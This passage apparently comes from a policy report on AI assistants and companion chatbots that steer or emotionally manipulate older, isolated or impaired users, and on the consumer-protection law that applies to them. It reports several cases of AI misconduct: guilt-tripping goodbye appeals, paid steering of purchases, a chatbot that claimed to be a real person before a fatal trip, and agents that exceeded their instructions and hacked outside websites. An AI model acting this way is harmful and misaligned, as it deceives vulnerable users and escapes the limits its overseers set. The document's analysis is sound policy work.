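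The researchers then reproduced the appeals in controlled chats with 3,300 American adults. The most effective appeals increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or to argue back, not because they enjoyed the chat. The appeals, especially the coercive ones, also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to drop the app.

That last result suggests that companies using the tactic may lose customers, but only those who are able to leave. An isolated man who regards the chatbot as his closest friend may take an appeal to guilt as a sign of affection. The study does not show whether his case is typical, because participants in the controlled chats had no long relationship with the chatbot. It also does not establish that the companies designed the appeals. A model can pick up such lines from the fiction and human conversation in its training data,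 and the company may just have had no reason to remove them. The rate of four in ten comes from companion apps, so it should not be assumed to hold for general assistants.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 2025) reports the best trial on prolonged use and loneliness. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, each randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The assigned conditions made only small and inconsistent differences. But people who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier on average, spent less time with other people, and showed more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more signs of problematic use.

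This doesn't prove that heavy use makes people lonely. The researchers randomized the type of conversation and not the amount, so people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and most participants used it for only a few minutes a day. Other experiments by De Freitas and colleagues found that talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness, including over a week of daily use. Both findings could be true if a conversation helps for an evening and heavy reliance goes along with a shrinking social life. Whichever way the causation runs, the people who use the product most are the ones doing worst. This creates a conflict of interest for a company that measures success by minutes of use, because it would count these users as successes.

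### Older, isolated and impaired users

The people in the shopping and advertising experiments were mostly not dependent users. Tang and colleagues' participants were 35 on average, and all worked at a desktop computer. Salvi and colleagues recruited regular e-book readers from an online panel and excluded anyone who failed an attention check, which would also tend to exclude people with cognitive impairment. Neither team selected people for isolation or disability. The simulated accounts in the ChatGPT audit differed by income and race but not by health.

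*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas, draws on research suggesting that older people could be either harder or easier to steer than younger ones. Older people tend to avoid effortful thinking about matters that are not important to them personally, so they might ignore a chatbot's arguments and keep their first opinion. But they also make more use of reminders and similar aids to spare their memory, and might rely on a chatbot in the same way. The study's hypothesis is that older adults, especially those with lower cognitive functioning, will change their judgments more often than younger ones. This hypothesis concerns decisions about whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and may not apply to purchases such as washing powder.

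None of these studies measured whether people with dementia follow sponsored advice more often than other people, or whether they understand a sponsorship label in the middle of a conversation. The purchase experiments lasted a single session, so they can't show what happens after an assistant has given someone the right bus times every day for a year. They also left the final choice to a person, a step that disappears when an agent places the order itself. No published test described here covers a shopping agent on the market, such as Alexa for Shopping, buying for someone who doesn't check.

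Researchers could test some of this without exposing vulnerable people to manipulation. The ChatGPT audit used simulated accounts that differed in income. A similar audit could vary signs of memory loss, such as asking the same question twice or forgetting last week's order, and record whether the ads, prices and recommendations change.

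## What does consumer protection law already forbid?

The main American rule against steering is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that is much older than AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, uses separate tests for deception and unfairness, and both depend on the effect on consumers. Under Section 5, a company may take a seller's money so long as it neither misleads its customers nor unfairly injures them, whereas a trustee must give up a secret commission even if the beneficiary lost nothing.

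### Deception

In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) said that a company deceives consumers if it says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. The misleading point must also be material, meaning that it would probably affect what the consumer buys or does. The agency doesn't have to find that the practice actually misled anyone.

Suppose the invented widow asks her assistant which washing powder to buy, and it recommends the $108 item without mentioning the seller's $5 payment. The FTC treats leaving out a useful fact as deceptive only if the omission makes something else misleading. A recommendation implies that the adviser chose on the merits, so hiding the $5 probably misleads her. The case is weaker if she tells a shopping agent to order washing powder, because the agent then recommends nothing. The FTC might need evidence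 that users expect such an agent to ignore payments from sellers.

The widow's dementia matters mainly to the second element. When a practice mainly affects or targets a particular group, such as the elderly or the terminally ill, the FTC judges it from the viewpoint of an ordinary member of that group. A provider that offers one assistant to everybody has not singled out people with dementia, and the FTC does not hold companies liable for misunderstandings by an unrepresentative few. This does not weaken the case against a hidden commission, which would fool a sharp shopper too. But if the label "sponsored" properly informs most users, the widow's forgetting it does not make the offer deceptive. The FTC would have a better case if the provider had used signs of memory loss to decide who saw the offer.

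The FTC normally presumes that information about cost is material. A provider could argue that the payment behind a recommendation is not material because disclosing it would not have changed what consumers chose. It could cite the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which a warning and labels did not significantly reduce sponsored choices. However, the FTC also presumes materiality when a seller knew that an ordinary consumer would need the missing fact to evaluate the product, and a provider that hides a commission would struggle to claim that it had not thought about it.

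The FTC is also slow to pursue cases over the kind of goods the widow buys. It looks closely before suing over products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, such as washing powder, on the theory that a seller who wants repeat business has little reason to lie. That theory fails when the customer can't remember the last packet and her assistant places the repeat order.

The FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, apply the deception test to recommendations. An endorser must clearly disclose any connection with the seller that the audience would not expect and that might affect how much weight people give the endorsement. If the endorsement targets older adults, they must be able to notice and understand the disclosure. The Guides define an endorser as a person, group or institution, or something that appears to be one. This definition covers a computer-generated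 influencer, but less clearly covers an assistant that everyone knows is software. The Guides themselves aren't binding, so the FTC would still have to prove deception. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* may fit an assistant better because it applies the same test to an advertisement's format, whoever or whatever delivers it.

The widow's case resembles one that the FTC settled in 2020 with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The FTC alleged that LendEDU promised objective rankings while selling positions in them to the companies it ranked. LendEDU paid $350,000. An AI provider that promised impartial advice but sold places in its assistant's ranking would run much the same risk.

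### Unfairness

A practice can be unfair without misleading anyone. The FTC (1980) requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress wrote this test into law in 1994. The FTC has since said that it misused its unfairness powers in the 1970s and then overcorrected by nearly abandoning them in the 1990s.

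The FTC also counts a small harm as substantial when it affects a large number of people. The widow loses only $216 a year, but if 100,000 customers each lost that much, the total would be $21.6 million.

Even if the provider returned all of its $13.5 million to users through lower fees, they would still be $8.1 million worse off, because the rest of their loss went to the sellers. The figures in this example therefore don't support the provider's likely reply that sellers' payments keep the assistant cheap, though that may be true of many advertising businesses. The provider's better argument is that the assistant could not exist without the commissions. The FTC would then have to weigh the value of the whole service, which for a blind or housebound user may be far more than $216.

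The hardest question is whether the injury was avoidable. The FTC ordinarily expects people to compare the alternatives and choose among them, and the provider would point out that most users could have checked the price. The provider couldn't rely on the fact that the widow could have hired an expert to check it, since the FTC recognizes that such precautions can cost too much to be practical. The agency also acts against sellers who withhold critical price information or exert undue influence over "highly susceptible" buyers. Its example of undue influence is the sale of fraudulent cures to cancer patients. But quietly favoring the $108 packet wouldn't qualify, because the FTC limits undue influence to practices close to coercion that cause significant injury.

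A companion chatbot that pleads with a lonely man not to log off comes closer to being an unfair practice. An old FTC case concerned a dance studio whose teams of salesmen would not let a customer leave the room until she signed a contract. But emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The FTC says only that it might in an extreme case with a clear tangible injury. The man's loneliness and guilt would probably not be enough without an injury such as months of subscription fees he had tried to stop paying.

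### Amazon Prime and the limits of a big settlement

The FTC has used these powers most successfully against dark patterns, designs that push people into choices they did not mean to make. In 2023 it reached an $18.5 million settlement with Publishers Clearing House, a sweepstakes company with many older customers. The agency alleged that the company's website led customers to think buying something would help them win.

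The largest case concerned Amazon's Prime subscription. The FTC alleged that Amazon enrolled millions of people without their consent and deliberately made cancelling difficult. Amazon settled in September 2025, soon after the trial began, without admitting wrongdoing (Axios, *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit*, 2025). It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, an average of about $43 each. So the FTC can act over individual losses much smaller than the widow's. Amazon also agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime, disclose the price and renewal terms plainly, and make cancelling as simple as signing up.

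An investigator could look at Amazon's screens, which were much the same for everyone. The FTC also had internal documents in which employees discussed the problem, and one employee called the business of winning subscriptions "a bit of a shady world". An AI assistant gives each user a different answer, so a screenshot can't show the whole practice. Investigators would need the provider's instructions to the assistant, its ranking code or the results of many tests.

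The FTC could also rely on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a law on online subscriptions that allows civil penalties. A first violation of Section 5 alone generally carries no fine, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's quickest way to get court-ordered refunds. The provider would therefore face the kind of penalty Amazon paid if the widow's assistant made it hard to stop paying her $8 monthly fee, but if the assistant steered her grocery purchases, the FTC might obtain little more than an order to stop.

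### The inquiry into companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC (2025) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. It used its power to conduct studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose. The first subject on its published list is how the companies make money from user engagement. The inquiry could produce the best evidence so far on the conflict of interest in companion chatbots.

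But the FTC's inquiry is mainly about children and teenagers. In a letter to the FTC, Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) pointed out that its orders divide young people into several age groups but put everyone aged 25 or over into one. The resulting data could not show whether an 82-year-old fares worse than a 30-year-old. The senators asked the FTC to examine older and disabled adults specifically. They cited Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old who had lost some of his ability to focus after a stroke. He suffered fatal injuries while travelling to meet a chatbot that had repeatedly told him it was a real person and given him an address.

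In June 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that he expected to publish the report sometime in 2027. He plans to apply existing law on deception, unfairness and false advertising, and to understand the market before suing anyone. He also expects the study to show what consumers expect of chatbots, evidence that a deception case about a shopping agent might otherwise lack. Under his leadership the FTC has withdrawn an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that people had used to produce fake reviews, because it considered the complaint an undue burden on AI innovation.

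The FTC's other work on AI companies concerns different dangers. The Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported a separate investigation after companies disclosed that their agents had exceeded instructions and hacked outside websites. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reported a proposed policy statement on political slant in AI systems that answer questions.

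### The European Union's two rules on vulnerability

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. A different standard applies when a practice is likely to distort only the behaviour of a clearly identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. If the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this, a court judges the practice by its effect on the average member of that group.

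This helps the widow where American law is weakest. A provider with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that some have dementia, even if it doesn't know which ones, and a regulator would not have to show that it targeted them. The regulator could argue that an average person with early dementia forgets the "sponsored" label before choosing. But it would also have to show a lack of professional diligence, and a company that labelled its advertisements in the usual way would have a credible defence.

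A 2019 amendment to the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive added a practice to the list of those that are always unfair: showing search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or paid ranking. A regulator does not have to prove that the practice changed anyone's choice. But the rule was written for lists of results, so it may not cover an agent that orders a single product without showing the user a list. The directive also forbids aggressive practices, including undue influence. Under the European Commission's 2021 guidance, the directive protects a user's decision to keep using a service, so a chatbot that appeals to guilt could violate the ban on aggressive practices before the user has spent any money.

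Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, more directly bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban holds only under certain conditions, and a regulator would have to prove each one.

| What the regulator must prove | The widow's case | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A company marketed or used an AI system | The provider offers the assistant | Low |
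| The person is vulnerable for one of the listed reasons | She is 82 and has dementia | Low for her, higher for someone who is only isolated |
| The system exploits that vulnerability | It takes advantage of her memory loss | High |
| Its aim or effect is to distort her behaviour materially | She buys 27 sponsored items a year that she would otherwise have passed over | Moderate |
| The distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | She loses $216 a year | High |

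An isolated man with an ordinary income may not qualify. The Act's preamble gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples of a specific social or economic situation, and living alone is not obviously similar to either.

Exploitation is hard to prove because the provider may steer everybody. If the assistant redirects 30% of purchases for both a retired accountant and a widow with dementia, the provider can argue that her dementia made no difference. The regulator might answer that the accountant can notice and object, but the business depends on customers who can't. Its case would be stronger if tests showed that the assistant steered users more when they seemed confused. The provider's intention matters less, because it is enough that the steering distorts customers' decisions.

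The other obstacle is that the widow's loss is small. The preamble recognizes financial harm and harm that accumulates over time, so a regulator could add up several years of losses. At $216 a year, she would lose $1,080 over five years, which may or may not be significant to a pensioner. The FTC can add together small losses by 100,000 people. It is uncertain whether a regulator enforcing the ban may do the same, because the article refers to significant harm to a person, although the preamble also mentions groups. The ban fits an assistant that talks a confused man into a ruinous loan much better than one that overcharges him for soap. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a regulator will want strong facts before seeking it.

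The EU may fill part of this gap with the Digital Fairness Act, a planned law on dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalization. The European Commission consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text before the act can become law, so it does not yet protect the widow.

### Britain's duty to deliver good outcomes

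In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty comes closer to what a dependent person needs. Since July 2023 it has required financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. They must also check that their prices offer fair value and that customers understand what they are told.

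The regulator's 2021 guidance describes a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm doesn't take appropriate care. It lists four causes: poor health, life events such as bereavement, low resilience to financial or emotional shocks, and limited capability, for example with numbers or technology. Vulnerability can therefore be temporary and needs no diagnosis. Firms must also monitor whether vulnerable customers do worse than others, so if a bank's assistant sold poor savings accounts mainly to forgetful customers, the bank ought to discover this from its own records.

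The Duty does not make a firm a fiduciary. Customers can't sue for a breach, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The Duty also covers only regulated financial business, so it may apply to an assistant that recommends a loan but not to one that orders washing powder.

In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 covers ordinary shopping. Its rules on unfair practices resemble the EU directive's, including the ban on undisclosed paid ranking. The Act adds a person's circumstances to age, health and credulity as possible reasons for vulnerability, which could help someone who is isolated or newly bereaved. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court.

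### The American states

American states have been more active than Congress in regulating chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve state laws on companion chatbots passed by September. The New York, California and Hawaii laws are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

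| Law or bill | Main requirement | Does it protect adults? | Does it address paid steering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve laws | Tell users that they are talking to an AI; respond to signs of suicide or self-harm | Yes | No |
| Ten of the twelve | Further safeguards, generally including limits on manipulative engagement and emotional dependence | No, minors only | No |
| New York S9051B | Restrict twelve kinds of companion feature | Only adults who have not shown their age | Not directly |
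| New Jersey A5607 (pending) | Strict liability for injuries; limits on the use of chat records | Yes | Partly, through limits on advertising data |

Most of the laws cover only chatbots that behave like people and sustain a relationship, although those of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have broader definitions. All except Hawaii's exempt business or other narrow uses, so they might not cover a shop's assistant. Several forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, and Colorado's law extends this to lawyers, dietitians and others. As Tobey and colleagues describe them, the common provisions would not stop a chatbot from disclosing that it is an AI and then recommending whichever seller paid most.

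The protections that lonely adults most need often apply only to minors. Typical measures ban points or rewards that encourage longer use, and ban discouraging a child from seeking help from adults. These laws do not stop a company from using the same methods on an isolated man of 70.

New York added a law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. It covers many general-purpose assistants and restricts features such as simulated emotion, flattery and unprompted emotional questions for users under 18, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026). Operators must treat every user as a minor until they establish that the user is an adult, so a dependent adult who never completes the age check would get the protections meant for minors. She might not be better off, because the law also restricts the use of health or personal information that a user gave in an earlier session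 or more than twelve hours before. The assistant might therefore be unable to use what she had told it about her medicines.

New Jersey's bill A5607 would affect providers' revenue more directly. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, explains that it would restrict the use of chat records for advertising and profiling, prohibit their sale and generally require their deletion after two years. It would also treat chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable for injuries even if they had taken all reasonable care. Each violation could cost $5,000. A committee approved the bill in October by five votes to one, with one abstention, and in mid-November it was awaiting action in another committee.

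Its limits on data would make it harder for a provider to find the customers least likely to object, but a seller could still pay for a better ranking without seeing any chat records. Its strict liability may help the widow less. Product liability law developed mainly to compensate people for bodily injury and damaged property, and courts often refuse to apply it to purely financial losses. She might get compensation if bad advice put her in hospital, but not if she overpaid for washing powder.

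### The case against wider duties, and who makes it

The industry's objections concern both cost and harm to users. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns that different rules in every state would burden companies without protecting children much. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms over blanket bans. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, objects that New York's law could force companies to restrict tutoring and coding tools, and that its vague wording may violate the right to free speech.

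Brinsa repeats an example of this problem from the Future of Privacy Forum. A child mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a sweet that contains peanuts. The chatbot may not be allowed to use the earlier conversation to warn her.

Privacy is another serious objection. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that represents Google, OpenAI and others, argues that companies can't verify that someone is a minor without invading their privacy. The problem would be worse with dementia, because an assistant would have to look for signs of illness to give special protection. This objection applies to rules that sort users into groups, but it has little force against a rule that protects everyone, such as a ban on undisclosed commissions.

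Some evidence suggests that companies have shaped the bills. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that bills in six states closely followed an Oregon law but limited its effect. Five exempted chatbots built into another service, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the state's attorney general. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes at a hearing in Hawaii. Transformer reasonably inferred from the similar wording that somebody had coordinated the bills, but this doesn't prove that Google wrote them. Bagchi said he had seen no model bill, and Google did not answer questions about its role. Campaigners use model bills too. New Jersey's A5607 follows one by the privacy group EPIC and two other organizations, as EPIC openly states.

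Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* recommends federal chatbot rules to protect minors. The rules would require notices that chatbots are not sentient and a procedure for conversations about self-harm, and they would ban game-like rewards. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* criticizes the plan for reserving a new regulator for exceptional dangers and leaving familiar harms largely to existing law. Overcharging a confused customer would be one of those familiar harms.

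Some advocates of binding rules share the industry's emphasis on children. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for a federal duty of care instead of the voluntary commitments companies prefer, but would limit that duty to minors. A duty of loyalty to adult users is still only proposed, for example in Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act.

### What a provider may still do

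Suppose the widow's provider follows good legal advice. It labels the $108 packet "sponsored", states the price correctly and never promises impartial advice. She reads the label, forgets it and accepts the offer 27 times a year.

In the United States the provider could probably keep its $135. The label would satisfy an ordinary user, and the FTC would struggle to show unfair injury because most people could easily have declined the purchase. The provider could also favour its own goods on the same terms, use her orders to learn its rivals' prices if its privacy policy allows it, and let a companion chatbot tell her each evening how much it will miss her. Older rules on financial advisers or care workers would help her only if the assistant did that kind of work.

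The same plan is legally riskier in the European Union. A regulator could use the vulnerable-consumer standard to challenge the label, and data protection law would make it hard to profile her as a person with dementia without her explicit consent. But a provider that labelled its offers clearly, treated all its users alike and kept each person's losses small would have a good chance of complying with both the directive and the AI Act.

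A British provider would face similar rules on shopping, and stricter ones if it also sold financial services. The widow's bank must check whether its assistant is producing bad results for forgetful customers, but the company whose assistant buys her washing powder with money from her account has no such duty.

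## What have earlier rules done about paid helpers of dependent people?

Frail and isolated people have long relied on carers to shop for them, nursing homes to look after their cash and advisers to invest their savings. Any of these helpers can profit from that trust. Ordinary consumer law catches few who do, so lawmakers have written narrower rules for particular jobs. Several are decades old, and their history shows how helpers and companies respond to them.

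### Gifts to carers

Courts can undo a gift or contract obtained through undue influence, the abuse of a relationship of trust or dependence. Undue influence is hard to prove because the pressure happens in private and the best witness is often dead or confused by the time anyone sues, so courts presume it in some cases. In England, a person who challenges a gift can raise this presumption by showing that the giver trusted the recipient with her affairs and that ordinary motives such as friendship don't explain a gift of that size. The recipient then has to show that the giver acted freely, usually by proving that she had independent advice.

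California has a stricter rule for carers. The California Court of Appeal explains that a court presumes fraud or undue influence when a dependent adult's will or similar document leaves something to her "care custodian". The presumption applies if she signed while the carer was providing services, or within 90 days before or after. A person of 65 or over is dependent if she cannot properly feed, house or look after herself, or if a mental impairment makes it hard for her to manage money or resist undue influence. Care includes companionship, shopping and help with finances, so the rule would cover a human paid to do what the invented widow's assistant does. *Probate Code section 21380*, as published by Public.Law, also covers a carer who marries or moves in with the person while looking after her.

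Suppose the widow changes her will to leave $50,000 to the woman who cooks and cleans for her. Her grandchildren can challenge the gift without finding out what the carer said to her, by showing only that the widow was dependent, that the carer worked for her, and when she signed. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Probate Code*, the carer must then disprove undue influence by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil courts normally use. If she fails, she pays the costs of the case, including reasonable lawyers' fees. The law doesn't let a person who drafted the document in their own favour try to disprove undue influence. The widow can protect a gift she really wants to make by seeing an independent lawyer, who advises her in private and certifies that she understands what she is doing.

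*The Uneasy Case for California's "Care Custodian" Statute* (2013) observes that California was for years the only state with a rule like this. Illinois and Nevada have since adopted versions. The original statute covered too many people. In 2006 the Supreme Court of California applied it to two friends who had taken an old woman into their home and nursed her, unpaid, until she died. The legislature had by then asked for a review, which the California Law Revision Commission (2008) carried out. The legislature later exempted unpaid carers who already had a personal relationship with the giver. Courts have read that exemption narrowly. The law firm Severson describes a ruling that a carer who receives free room and board does not count as unpaid.

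The rule can still defeat the wishes of some lonely people who want to reward a carer who was kind to them but will never get round to seeing a lawyer. It is also enforced only if somebody sues, because no agency inspects wills, and a person with no family may have nobody to bring a case.

### Money held on someone's behalf

American nursing homes often hold residents' spending money, and a home could easily take some of it or use it to pay for things that public insurance already covers. Federal rules for homes in the Medicare and Medicaid programs forbid them to require residents to hand over their money. If a resident asks in writing for the home to hold her money, the home becomes a fiduciary for it. The home must keep any amount above $100, or above $50 if Medicaid pays for her care, in an interest-bearing account separate from its operating money. It must also record each resident's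 share, send a statement every quarter, and provide a bond or similar security against loss.

State inspectors look at these accounts when they survey a home, about once a year. *USA Today* reported in 2013 that inspectors had cited more than a thousand homes for mishandling residents' funds. Keeping residents' money separate from the home's makes theft easier to find, because the residents' balances should add up to the amount in the bank. But the balances still add up when a home buys a resident an overpriced armchair and records the price correctly.

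When the Social Security Administration decides that someone cannot manage their own benefits, it pays the benefits to a representative payee, who is usually a relative but may be an organisation. Several million Americans have one. The payee must spend the money on the beneficiary's current needs, save whatever is left and keep it separate from their own money. The law generally bars creditors who sell the beneficiary goods or services from serving as payee, but it makes exceptions, for example for licensed care homes.

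Many payees must also report each year, on a short form, how much of the money they spent on food and housing, how much they spent on other things, and how much they saved. They do not normally attach receipts. A National Research Council committee concluded in 2007 that the form was a poor way to detect misuse and that misuse was more common than the agency's records indicated.

Henry's Turkey Service, a Texas company, shows what such a form can miss. For more than thirty years it housed men with intellectual disabilities in an old schoolhouse in Atalissa, Iowa, and sent them to work in a turkey plant. The company was their employer, landlord and representative payee at once. It kept most of their wages and benefits as payment for room, board and care, leaving each man about $65 a month. A payee who overcharges for lodging can truthfully report that the money was spent on housing. The arrangement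 ended in 2009, after one man's sister discovered how little he had saved and told a newspaper. A jury later awarded the men $240 million, which a legal cap reduced to $1.6 million.

In 2018, Congress excused spouses and many parents from the annual form and paid disability-rights organisations in each state to review other payees. Their reviewers visit, compare the payee's records with bank statements and talk to the beneficiary. They can ask about things the form can't show, such as whether the beneficiary has a winter coat.

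### Commissions on investments and mortgages

Until 31 December 2012, British financial advisers usually earned commission from the companies whose products they recommended. An adviser who placed £50,000 in a fund might receive 3%, or £1,500. The fund company recovered the cost through its charges, so many clients believed the advice was free. Since then, the regulator has banned advisers from taking commission on new recommendations of retail investments. The adviser must instead agree a fee with the client, who can have it deducted from the investment.

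Europe Economics, a consultancy that reviewed the change for the regulator in 2014, found that sales of products that used to pay high commissions had fallen. The ban did not fully end the conflict. In 2013 the regulator found that some product companies were paying advice firms for services such as training and research, under agreements that could give the firms a new reason to favour those companies.

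Many people with modest savings lost their adviser or never found one. According to the *Financial Advice Market Review*, which the British government and regulator published in 2016, the share of advice firms that required clients to have more than £100,000 rose from 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. The commission ban was one cause. A client with £10,000 who once paid £300 through hidden charges may refuse an open fee of £500, and an adviser may not be able to do the work for less. Banks were also withdrawing from advice after fines for bad selling, and advisers had to meet higher qualification standards from the date the ban began.

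The economist Boehm studied the effects of banning commissions on retirement annuities, which are contracts that turn savings into an income for life. A ban removes the distortion that commissions cause, but it leaves some retirees to choose without advice. It also raises prices, because it leaves insurers with more customers who expect to live a long time. Boehm estimates that these harms roughly cancel the benefit.

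The American rule on mortgages is narrower. Before the 2008 financial crisis, lenders often paid a broker more for arranging a loan at a higher interest rate than the borrower qualified for. Since 2011, the rule has barred anyone from basing a broker's or loan officer's pay on the loan's terms, such as its interest rate. A lender may still pay a fixed percentage of the amount borrowed. A broker who takes a fee from the borrower may not also take one from the lender.

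The rule therefore lets lenders pay brokers but removes brokers' reason to prefer the more expensive of two loans of the same size, though they still have some reason to recommend a larger loan. Because the rule governs pay, an investigator can check compliance in payroll records without reconstructing any conversation. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau accused Castle & Cooke Mortgage, a Utah lender, of paying its loan officers quarterly bonuses for higher rates. The company settled for about $9 million in refunds and a $4 million penalty. The rule's effect on what borrowers pay is harder to isolate because the lending market it was meant to fix had already collapsed when it took effect.

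### What a fiduciary duty did to annuity sales

The United States has argued for a decade over whether people who sell retirement products should be fiduciaries. Under a 1975 test, someone who advises on a retirement plan's investments for a fee is a fiduciary only if the advice is regular and fits the client's needs, and both sides understand that it will be a primary basis for decisions. An insurance agent who persuades a man to move his life savings into an annuity can avoid fiduciary duty because the agent advised him only once.

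In 2016 the Department of Labor extended the duty to most such sales, but a federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018. A similar rule followed in 2024, but two Texas courts suspended it before it took effect. InvestmentNews' *Texas court tosses Biden-era DOL fiduciary rule, handing win to industry groups* (2026) reported that one of those courts set the rule aside in a final judgment on 17 March 2026. The Department of Labor (2026) removed the rule the next day, restored the 1975 test and said it had no plans for a new rule. Its assistant secretary, Daniel Aronowitz, said the 2024 rule had wrongly treated brokers and insurance agents as fiduciaries where no relationship of trust and confidence existed. Brokers must still follow Regulation Best Interest, a securities rule that requires them to act in a customer's best interest but lets them earn commissions.

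In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) examined sales of variable annuities, whose value depends on investment funds the buyer chooses. Insurers typically pay brokers more for selling the more expensive annuities. The economists estimated that sales were four times as sensitive to the broker's interests as to the investor's. The Department of Labor's 2016 rule failed, but sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52% after the department proposed it.

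The large fall in sales of expensive annuities suggests that firms started to change their products and sales before anyone could penalise them under the rule, which courts later threw out. But the fall helps customers only if they do something better with their money. Because the comparison is over time, other changes in the market may also explain part of the fall.

Courts in only some American states treat brokers as fiduciaries. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) uses this difference to measure the duty's effect. It compares individual sales of deferred annuities, which start paying out later, on either side of state borders, and uses advisers who owe the duty everywhere as a further comparison. The duty raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by about 0.25 percentage points a year, or about $250 a year on savings of $100,000.

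The duty could produce this result in two ways. It might raise every firm's fixed costs, such as training and paperwork, so that some firms leave and the remaining ones happen to give better advice. Or it might make bad advice more expensive to give, for example because clients can sue over it. A rule that works mainly by driving firms out could leave some places or people without an adviser. Bhattacharya and colleagues found both effects. In their simulations, making the duty stricter always improved the quality of advice. That is good evidence against the claim that a strict duty must make advice worse, but it doesn't establish that people with small savings would still get advice.

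### A paid prompt in doctors' software

Practice Fusion gave doctors free medical records software and made money from drug companies and others. While a doctor had a patient's record open, the software could show an alert suggesting a test or a treatment. The company sold an opioid maker the chance to shape one of these alerts. In its charges against the opioid maker, the Department of Justice identified it as Purdue Pharma, which produced OxyContin.

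The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion admitted was true, describes the deal from the sales pitch to the alert on the doctor's screen. In 2014 a salesperson was warned in an internal email that letting a sponsor's money influence clinical decisions raised legal problems that an advertising banner did not. In 2015 the company pitched an alert based on the drug maker's "brand objectives", which included reaching patients who had never taken opioids. Practice Fusion's staff estimated that the alert would bring in 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. They left the estimate out of the written proposal and planned to explain it to the drug maker in person.

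The contract, signed in 2016 and worth $959,700, stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage prescriptions of the drug maker's own products. Meanwhile, one of the drug maker's marketing employees was proposing changes to the alert to make such prescriptions more likely. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved a draft that listed extended-release opioids among the treatments, despite having no experience in treating pain or prescribing these drugs.

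The finished system prompted doctors to record how much pain a patient was in, ask detailed questions about it, and then choose a treatment plan from a menu of nine options. One option was "opioid therapy", with extended-release drugs mentioned in brackets. The system never told doctors to prescribe an opioid, but the menu was biased because it gave opioids the same prominence as physical therapy or paracetamol, while federal guidelines published that spring preferred other treatments for chronic pain and reserved extended-release opioids for severe, continuous cases.

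The alert ran from July 2016 to spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. Doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. Some of that difference may exist because the doctors who received it saw more patients in pain, but Practice Fusion itself told the drug maker in a presentation that prescriptions were shifting toward these drugs. Its data also indicated that these drugs were the least effective of the treatments it compared, with only 39% of patients reporting less pain. A lawyer for the drug maker attended the presentation and considered pausing the program, but it continued for more than two years.

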